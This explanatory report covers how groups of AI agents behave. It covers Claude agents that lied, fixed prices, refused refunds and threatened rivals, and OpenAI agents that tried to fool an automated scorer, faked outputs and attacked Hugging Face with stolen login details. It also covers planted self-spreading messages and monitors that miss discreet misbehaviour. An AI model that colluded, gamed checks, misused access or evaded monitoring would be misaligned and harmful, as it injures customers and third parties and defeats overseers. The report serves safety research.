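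Sol also treated its customers better than Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. An agent doesn't need a partner to exploit people who can't retaliate. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and computing effort, and that there was no clear penalty.

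### Did training cause the cartels?

Claude models lied, formed cartels, refused refunds and threatened rivals in the Arena. Anderson recounts that Anthropic traced this behavior to two parts of the models' training, one on running a business and one on resisting hostile agents. The second was meant to protect Claude from exploitation. It could have taught the models that business partners are enemies, though that is only a guess about the mechanism.

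Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and no longer showed the deception that Andon Labs had seen before. The training therefore seems to explain the deception better than the price-fixing. This would make sense, because a profit-seeking agent can discover without special training that a price war reduces profits.

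Opus 4.8 also did worse in the Arena than earlier models, so a principal who looked only at profits would have preferred an earlier model that lied. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, which found ways to rationalise bad behaviour. If Anthropic kept the suspect training out of Fable 5, something else must be able to produce the same conduct.

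No real customer lost money in any of these runs. An agent that suspects it is playing a game may regard a cartel as a clever move, and it might behave better when running a real shop. Still, the games show that current models can propose a cartel and understand why it is profitable and how to cheat on it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents cooperated against a real company on a much larger scale. The two main accounts come from OpenAI, which ran the agents, and from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

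OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

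All the agents could install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there that other agents could see. It created one whose name was a request for help. Others found it and replied in the same way, and three hours later 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

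The agents exchanged questions, stolen login details, attack code and reports of failed experiments. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. To avoid damaging each other's work, agents posted HOLD to reserve a shared resource or VETO to block a plan. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. When impersonation became a problem, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and agents signed 429 messages to prove who had written them.

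Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Instead of submitting the calculated flags, they spent days on ways to deceive this check, such as faking the record or replacing the target program with an easier one. METR's understanding is that no such check existed and that the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop it, partly because the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

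### How other agents influenced the decision to join

More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board around when the attack began joined in the attack. METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and classify each attacker's reasons for joining, of which there could be several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
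| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they learned of an opportunity from the board, and a minority joined because another agent gave them a job. Agents could also use other agents' behaviour as an excuse. Anderson quotes one that decided to continue the attack because of "peers doing it".

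Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent concluded the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. The group could also restrain its members. When an agent that had found access to an email account asked the others whether it should write to a dataset's owner, ethical objections stopped the plan.

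Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the rest. Finding out how the scorer worked required experiments that could ruin an agent's task, so coordinators looked for volunteers that had little budget left. They sometimes applied pressure, as when one told a reluctant recruit that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. Another agent agreed to end its run even though it still had a very large budget. It had already seen its flag and believed the scorer would disqualify it, so it reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

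METR saw almost no bargaining and no agents that took from the board while avoiding work for it. The agents had little to gain by betraying each other, because one agent's success in ExploitGym does not reduce another's, and a method of cheating still works after an agent has shared it. A price cartel, by contrast, needs the threat of retaliation because a member that undercuts the agreed price takes customers from the others. OpenAI also thinks the agents were inclined to cooperate because it had trained its models to work with other agents.

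### What remains disputed

OpenAI's report states that the agents wanted to find the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July, before METR's investigation. METR thinks that most of them wanted to understand the scorer. In its sample, this was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though METR admits that the two motives were often hard to separate. The motive matters for predicting what such agents would do next, because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it has found one, while an agent that wants to influence how people judge its work has a reason to attack the judging process.

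The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The faked outputs were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means a different set of records. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and showed little interest in fooling people.

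It's unclear how much the group changed its members. Anderson thinks the group made the agents' misbehaviour worse, but he points out that agents rarely found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's data fit this, since agents with harder tasks and more time to reason could be more likely to join. A group of agents that were already cheating would look bad even if joining had no effect on them.

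METR can't tell how much of the agents' coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. It believes the agents reached several milestones that one long-running agent probably could not have reached. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

METR's own findings may be biased or incomplete. METR had too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. It noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any important omissions are marked in the report.

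### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and similarity

Collusion is explicit if the agents communicate an agreement, as they did in Anthropic's private channel. It is tacit if they never discuss one but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Competition law in most countries forbids explicit agreements between sellers but usually does not forbid a seller from reading a rival's price list and charging the same. An agent that understands the law might therefore stop sending messages and coordinate through price lists instead. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 seemed able to identify a legal boundary and find a way around it.

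Agents can also behave alike without colluding. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started to build a game at the same moment, and 18 of them independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Similarity can also prevent cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

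If three copies of one model all charge 15, an outsider can't tell from the prices whether they are colluding. An experimenter can change the market and see what happens:

| Change | Explicit agreement | Tacit collusion | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again without private messages | Prices probably fall | Prices stay high | Prices stay the same |
| Hide the rivals' prices and sales | Prices fall, as cheating is hard to detect | Prices fall | Prices stay the same |
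| Force one seller to cut its price briefly | Others retaliate, then raise prices again | Others retaliate, then raise prices again | Others carry on as before |
| Make it likely that each round is the last | Prices fall | Prices fall | Prices stay the same |
| Replace some copies with another developer's model | Prices may stay equal | Prices may stay equal | Prices drift apart |

An honest competitor also responds when a rival is forced to cut its price, so a response alone does not show retaliation. Agents that retaliate cut their prices by more than would be profitable in that round, to punish the rival, and then raise them together.

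The fourth test can use the cartel condition directly. If each round has a 20% chance of being the last, δ is at most 0.8. A cartel of three needs a δ of at least 0.67, so it can hold, but a cartel of eight needs at least 0.875 and should collapse. If both groups charged the same high price anyway, habit would probably explain this better than fear of retaliation.

Anthropic's pricing game already includes the first test. The agents kept matching prices without private messages, which rules out an explicit agreement in that version. The matching could still come from tacit collusion, similarity between the agents, or ordinary competition. Hiding the public board would be an obvious next step.

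### Telling imitation from coincidence in a real incident

Investigators cannot rerun a real incident with one thing changed, so they have to reconstruct what each agent had read before it acted. METR did this for the mailboxes on the message board, which were folders where others could leave messages for a particular agent. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, since METR believes it had not seen the first mailbox. A third agent later copied the idea after looking into somebody's mailbox, noting in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention.

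The agents sometimes got this wrong themselves. The agent that founded the board thought many others had discovered messaging at the same time it had, but they had mostly followed its example.

Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, the agents were explicitly cooperating, since they divided up the work and shared what they had stolen. It is less clear whether the decision to join was also explicit cooperation. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, so news from the board clearly mattered. But most of the agents ran on the same model, had the same kind of task and drew the same conclusion from the news, and only a quarter of METR's sample were following an assignment. The idea had also come up without this board in May, when an agent in a training run used somebody's exposed login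 token to search Hugging Face for a file it needed.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. Cutting the agents' communication would have stopped them from sharing login details and attack code. A thousand separate agents could still have had the same bad idea, but far fewer would have managed to carry it out.

### Rivals and copies as partners

Opposed agents can combine, as the Arena cartels show, but they face problems that the agents on the board mostly avoided. Sharing a discovery can hurt the agent that shares it. Suppose two vending agents could break into a supplier's system together. Each would gain 3 from the break-in, but each would also get access that it could use in later disputes, reducing the other's payoff by c. They should cooperate only if c is less than 3. For agents with compatible goals, c is close to zero.

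Opposed agents also have to agree on how to divide the proceeds, and the one with the better bargaining position may hold out for more. They have to guard against sabotage too. Anyone could post on the OpenAI agents' board under any name. For most of the week this did little harm because few agents had a reason to lie, but a rival could have wrecked the project with a few false HOLD messages.

Copies of one model also have the advantage of understanding each other easily. METR noticed that agents immediately grasped very terse messages, even without the context an outsider would have needed. But agents can cooperate without sharing a model, and sharing one doesn't guarantee cooperation. METR's data include 122 transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol agents that used the board alongside the research model, while Anthropic's three identical Claude agents sabotaged each other when each had to write the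 same backend in a different language. Compatible goals therefore seem to matter more than identical weights, although both models on the board came from OpenAI and may have learned similar habits.

Price-fixing is probably the easiest form of collusion for agents with opposed goals. Each seller collects money from its own customers, so there are no shared proceeds to divide, and sellers can see from public prices who has cheated. A joint attack on a company requires much more trust.

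Outsiders can exploit this lack of trust. Competition authorities often spare the first member of a cartel that confesses, which gives each member a reason to confess before one of the others does. The same offer would tempt an agent like Sol, which broke its own cartel for a cent. It would have less effect on agents willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

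## What changes with the number and similarity of agents

A group of agents can behave in ways that none of its members would alone. One agent that asks a server for a free slot 30 times a second gets its slot and does little harm. If every agent does this, hardly any get one. The outcome depends on the number of agents and how similar they are. A thousand copies of one model can send a thousand times as many requests as a single copy, but together they may not have much more information than one copy has.

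### Ten agents that fail together

Suppose ten agents check a firm's payments, and a fraudulent payment goes through only if all ten approve it. Each agent approves 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten approve a given fraud is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³.

Now suppose that half the time, either all the agents spot the fraud or none does. This could happen if they run on the same model and a forged invoice that fools one fools them all. The rest of the time, their mistakes are independent. All ten then fail together in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% of cases. Each agent still catches 95% of frauds, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the risk that they all fail together. Adding ninety more agents of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

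The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is 0.5. In general, if the errors of N agents have a correlation of ρ between each pair, the agents' average judgement is about as reliable as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are about as reliable as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above two.

Real agents can be even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market gained little from having ten agents.

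*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that agents can also fail together just because some cases are hard. Suppose no agent misses an easy fraud and each independently misses 10% of hard ones. If half of all frauds are hard, each agent misses 5% overall, but two agents both miss 0.5% of frauds, instead of the 0.25% expected if all frauds were equally hard. Replacing one agent with a different model would help only if different frauds were hard for that model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly accounts for shared difficulty by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, since models that fail for unrelated reasons should often give different wrong answers.

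Principals have little reason to avoid using the same agents as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this point to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Likewise, a firm that picks the most accurate model gets the benefit, while everyone bears the risk that all firms will fail at the same time. But firms can use different models without losing much accuracy, because equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases.

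### How alike Claude agents are

In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. In another, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have asked what the others were building. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

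Identical choices can be harmful when agents depend on a shared resource or on each other, though it does no harm for two stories to have the same title. The agents that all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did so even though they could talk to each other.

Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs in a queue on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

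The agents' similarity probably only partly explains why they flooded the queue. An agent that asks more often than its rivals may get more jobs, so agents of different kinds might also have flooded it. However, identical agents are likely to discover the benefit of asking more often at about the same time, so none of them keeps waiting patiently. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but its success would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

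Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Liars and lone witnesses

Similar agents could make up for their similarity if each knew something different and they pooled what they knew, but they would then have to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The agent couldn't see the routes itself, but four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. It could find the liar only by noticing that a report contradicted the others.

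Newer models did better. Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In the opposite kind of test, called a hidden profile, the agent that disagrees with the group may be right. Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same three points for Ben, and each also knows one point for Ana that the others don't. Ana is the better candidate by four points to three, but each agent at first sees three points for Ben and only one for Ana. They will choose Ana only if they share what they know and take one another's points seriously.

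Anthropic ran 400 episodes of such tasks per model, in which groups of four agents talked and then voted. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The tasks were easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time.

People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent far more time discussing what everyone already knew than what only one member knew. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compared people with GPT-4.1 agents on such tasks. Before discussion, when each participant had only some of the facts, 12.5% of people's answers and 0.8% of the agents' answers were right. When participants had all the facts, 60.4% of people's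 answers and 73.3% of the agents' were right. The agents had more to gain from sharing information, but they mostly settled on what they already had in common.

Making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but would also make the agents easier to deceive. Suppose one agent contradicts the rest in 100 decisions, lying in 50 of them and knowing a decisive fact in the other 50. A listener will be right 50 times whether it always or never believes that agent, and any fixed level of trust in between gives the same result on average. The listener does better only if it can tell when the agent is lying.

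Human institutions help people judge when to trust others. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain from their testimony, and they protect lone witnesses against pressure. Anthropic notes that agents have few such institutions. Mythos 5's strong results in both tests suggest that a more capable model can partly make up for the lack by judging better when to trust.

### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

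Sometimes agents only need to agree on an option, and it doesn't matter which, as when drivers choose a side of the road. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then saw the opinions of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

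Most models leaned towards the majority. De Marzo and colleagues call the strength of this tendency the majority force, β. Let m be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold opinion B. An agent then chooses A with probability

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If 30 of 50 agents hold A, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.6, which only maintains the existing majority. With β = 3, the probability is 0.77, so the majority tends to grow.

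For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a critical size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the minimum at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. All these models are old, and the more capable among them could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so the limit for current models may be much higher.

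De Marzo himself told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the agents' agreement does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. The agents also had nothing to lose by giving way, whereas rival agents would care which option won.

### Small groups are a lottery, large ones are not

Agents can reach a convention without seeing the whole group. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and each proposes a name for the same thing. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed that groups of language models can settle on a common name this way. The groups also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents had no preference.

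*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a similar game in which GPT-4o agents had to choose between "Dog" and "Cat". With eight agents, the winning word varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently. The paper compares the small groups to small animal populations, in which a gene can spread to every member by chance. An agent treats another's early random choice as evidence and repeats it to others.

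Even a weak bias decides the result in a large group, because luck averages out. Suppose each agent starts with a 55% chance of saying "Cat". After everyone has spoken once, "Dog" is ahead in 26% of groups of eight but in only 0.2% of groups of 800.

A group's bias can differ from that of its members. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Interaction between agents could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues simulated the largest groups from the models' measured probabilities.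 Every group ran on a single model, so groups that mix models may behave differently.

The naming games gave agents different information from the experiments in which large groups could not agree, so the results need not conflict. De Marzo's agents read a list of everyone's opinions, and the majority influenced them less as the list grew. In the naming games, each agent dealt with one partner at a time, regardless of group size. A test of eight agents could therefore mislead a developer about how a larger group would behave. The larger group might lose the ability to agree, or a bias that looked like noise in the test might decide every outcome.

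### Groups that get stuck

A group can also stay with an option that its members would not normally choose. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment in which agents see everyone's opinion, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on real issues. It adds a bias h to the formula, so an agent chooses A with probability ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

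When β = 3 and h = 0.2, agents prefer A, and an agent in an evenly divided group chooses it with probability 0.77. If 95% of the group already holds B, that probability falls to about 0.015, so the group stays with B, although it would have chosen A from an even start.

This happened with Google's Gemma 3 27B on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex. Groups of 50 that started evenly divided moved to gender identity, but when 90% started with biological sex, almost every group kept that view. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewables. The theory predicted that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma and about 30% for ChatGPT.

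An attacker could use this by adding agents that never change their minds and withdrawing them once the group has switched. In one test, adding 35 such agents permanently switched a group of 50. De Marzo and colleagues describe such attackers as small in number, but these made up about 40% of the enlarged group. An attacker that can open accounts cheaply might still be able to add that many. In this study, "misalignment" means only that a group departs from its usual preference, which may or may not hurt anyone.

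### The Flag Game

In these opinion games, there is no way to tell whether a group is right. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) showed each agent only a small piece of a country's flag. The agents exchanged guesses in pairs and tried to name the country.

In groups of only GPT-4o agents, talking improved accuracy, and groups of 16 did best. As groups grew, they agreed on a wrong country less often but split more often between the right country and another plausible one. The increase in splits was gradual, so 16 is not a sharp limit. In one game, four agents had too little evidence to recognise France, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

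Pavlova and Tanaka explain the splits by the evidence that agents hold. A piece of Yemen's flag that contains black rules out Austria, while a red and white piece can look Austrian. An agent with a clear piece rarely changes its mind, and agents with unclear pieces copy what they hear. Suppose each piece has a 10% chance of clearly showing the true country and a 5% chance of clearly suggesting a rival:

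| Group size | Someone has clear evidence for the truth | Someone has clear evidence for the rival | Only the truth has clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 29% |
| 16 | 81% | 56% | 37% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 96% | 4% |

A group does best when at least one agent firmly supports the correct answer and none firmly supports the rival answer, which is most likely in a medium-sized group. Once both answers have firm supporters, neither side can convert the other, and the agents in between keep hearing both answers.

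This explains the splits better than it explains the drop in accuracy. If unclear agents copied either answer as readily as the other, the average share of agents with the right answer would keep rising with group size. Pavlova and Tanaka reproduce the drop by assuming that unclear agents adopt one answer more readily, and they chose some of the model's values to fit the experiment.

Large groups were also harder to correct. Giving one eighth of the agents a much clearer piece of a flag raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight and by about 17 points in groups of 128. However, a split group still has agents with the right answer, while a group that has agreed on the wrong one may have nobody left to correct it.

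Teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone, although the two models were about equally accurate individually. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 made more guesses that did not fit. Because the models made different errors, each could correct some of the other's.

The experiments also show that the right amount of trust depends on how agents communicate. When every agent could see all current guesses, telling them to make better use of those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on each other spread mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about real swarms from this game.

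### How ideas spread between agents

Agents can pass on goals as well as guesses. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them to others. They used an automated search to find effective messages, then planted them in one member of a team of six coding agents. A love of whales spread on every model they tested, and some agents dropped their work to plan a whale translation project. The idea that AI should dominate people spread on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not on GPT-5.4 or the two Claude models.

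To spread widely, an idea must also be passed on many times. If an agent passes it on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea reaches a growing number of agents when each meets more than 1/p others. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with chains of agents that met briefly and then forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. Agents that had saved a planted message in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so it could spread if each met about two others. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, so each would need to meet about six. Preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions would therefore probably slow the spread of such messages considerably.

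Many ideas changed as agents passed them on. One message about the agents' dependence on American technology became one about the type of computer they ran on. Agents busy with a task often forgot to pass the message on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all transmission, and some of the warned agents persuaded others to delete the message.

More capable models were not always more resistant to messages that asked for a particular action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

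Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of a major success. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research that may explain why. Agents on Moltbook mostly follow their own configuration files and react little to what others post, although editing an agent's file can change its behavior a great deal.

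The Hugging Face attackers' false belief about the scorer spread much more successfully, though nobody had designed it to. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, a few agents formed it after reading the research paper on their test, and others picked it up from the message board. The belief was plausible and mattered to every agent with the same task, so they had good reason to share it. A warning about mind viruses might not have stopped it, because it looked like ordinary useful advice.

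### Agentic microphysics

If group behaviour depends on who sees what and when, designers could influence it without changing the agents. They could change rules such as who can message whom, what each agent can see, who acts first and what the agents remember. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research method based on this idea. The term refers to the study of local interactions, in which one agent's output becomes another's input.

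In this method, researchers choose a harmful group outcome, write local rules that might produce it, and run agents under those rules to see whether the outcome appears. They then change the rules to find what prevents it, and compare the results with data from real systems. For the job queue, they might limit how often each agent can ask for a place, then test whether more jobs get through. Changing the rules can work better than instructing the agents. Pierucci and colleagues cite the *Institutional AI* study of simulated markets, in which rules enforced from outside reduced collusion, whereas a ban in the agents' instructions could fail.

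The researchers' own example is a news feed of 48 items, modelled on Moltbook. They shuffled the order before each visit and varied whether agents could see how many likes an item had. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few items on the page. Likes affected their choices only among those items, and many likes had no more effect than a few.

Because the items were shuffled, different agents saw different items at the top. If a real site showed everyone the same order, agents with this habit would all choose the same items without copying each other. Giving each agent a different order could prevent this, but hiding the likes would do little to help. Whoever controlled the order could also direct the attention of thousands of agents at once.

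A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce an outcome, but other rules may be at work in the real case. For example, a simulation could reproduce sellers' matching prices through explicit agreement, tacit collusion or similarity alone. Comparison with real data is meant to settle such questions, but it is the hardest stage. Pierucci and colleagues accept that simulations with language models are difficult to validate because the models are opaque and their answers vary. They had not published the news-feed study when they wrote the proposal, and their account of it includes no comparison with a real site.

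A mechanism found with one model may also be absent in the next. For example, most groups of Claude agents failed the hidden-profile test, but groups running on Mythos 5 mostly passed under the same rules. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments whenever the agents changed, and test mixtures of models as well as groups of identical copies.

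## Which agents persist: training, selection and drift

The mix of agents changes over time as developers train new models, customers choose between them, users copy whatever works, and people remove agents that misbehave. These selection pressures can make some kinds of agent more common than others.

A small advantage is enough for one type of agent to become the majority if it lasts. Suppose 1% of agents are pushy negotiators. If their number grows by 20% a month while the number of other agents stays the same, they will be the majority in a little over two years, even if nobody wanted this.

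Training can change agents much faster, because when a developer replaces a model, every agent that runs on it changes at once. Customers influence what developers train for, but they see an agent's price and results more easily than how it treats others, so they may unknowingly reward underhanded conduct. Users who copy an agent may also copy its instructions and memory, along with any bad habits it has picked up.

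Removing misbehaving agents only works on the ones that are caught. Suppose 50 misbehaving agents are careless and 50 are discreet, and a monitor catches 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the discreet ones. It removes half of the 100 agents, but 45 of the 50 that remain are discreet. If owners then copy the survivors until there are 100 again, the monitor will catch only 18 of them next time.

An agent that no one replaces can also drift, meaning that it changes as its memory fills up and it adapts to the agents around it.

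### The hawk–dove game

The hawk–dove game, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows how many aggressive agents a population can sustain. Two agents meet and both want a prize worth V. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser pays a cost of C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs are:

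| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk gets** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove gets** | 0 | 1 |

Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's average minus the dove's is therefore (V − pC)/2, which is positive when p is below V/C and negative when p is above it. If the type with the higher average becomes more common, the share of hawks settles at V/C.

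In the hawk-dove game, hawks fight for a resource and doves give way to them. If the resource is worth V = 2 and losing a fight does harm C = 6, a third of agents are hawks at equilibrium. If C falls to 3, two thirds are hawks. If C is no larger than V, the doves disappear.

Total damage rises when each fight does less damage, because fights become more common. Two hawks meet in p² of all encounters, which is one in nine at C = 6 and four in nine at C = 3. Each fight does half as much damage at C = 3, but fights are four times as frequent, so the average damage per encounter doubles from 0.67 to 1.33.

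The game assumes each agent always behaves the same way, but agents could instead follow the rule "fight if I was here first, otherwise give way". If everyone does this, nobody fights, and a hawk can't do better than the others as long as C is larger than V. The rule works only if both agents agree on who came first. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used a similar convention when they posted HOLD to reserve a shared resource.

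### What losing costs an agent that has a backup

An animal that loses a fight may die, but an owner can restore a deleted agent from a backup, so the agent loses only the work it did since that backup. If that work is worth 1 and the prize is worth 2, the loss C is less than the prize V, and the model predicts a population of hawks. Damage to a shared server does not raise C unless the loser or its owner has to pay for it.

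If every agent that loses a fight also forfeits a deposit of 5, the cost C rises from 1 to 6 and the share of hawks falls to a third. Losing an identity with a good record would have a similar effect, as would a rule that makes owners wait before restoring an agent. However, these measures would also punish an agent that lost while only defending itself.

Fining agents for using force, whether they win or lose, avoids part of this problem. If a hawk pays an average fine of F per encounter, the stable share of hawks is (V − 2F)/C. With V = 2 and C = 3, an average fine of 0.5 halves the share of hawks from two thirds to one third. If an overseer catches hawks in one encounter out of four, each fine has to be 2 to keep that average. The overseer would still have to tell an attacker from a defender.

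Banning backups would also make losing more expensive, but it would make surprise attacks more attractive, because the victim could not recover.

### What different kinds of training reward

The hawk–dove game assumes that more successful strategies become more common. Developers can override this by training agents to behave differently, but they also have commercial reasons to train agents to work in groups. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The team used 3.75 times as many tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

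At the time, developers mostly coordinated such teams with detailed instructions that fixed each agent's role. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to divide up the work themselves. It also expected some customers to prefer a cheaper single agent, so teams should spread fastest where the work is valuable and easy to split, as in programming. But not every task benefits from a team. Anderson notes that Anthropic's swarms found about as many security flaws per token as single agents did.

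What agents learn in a group depends on how the developer rewards them. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to either raise or lower a colleague's score by 3. The table shows how each choice changes the agent's reward.

| The developer rewards | Helping | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The team's total score | +2 | −4 |
| The agent's lead over its colleague | −4 | +2 |
| The agent's own score | −1 | −1 |

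Rewarding an agent's own score can encourage sabotage, although it looks harmless in the table. If the two agents run competing shops, some of the points that one loses go to the other, and sabotage raises the saboteur's score once it gets more than a third of them.

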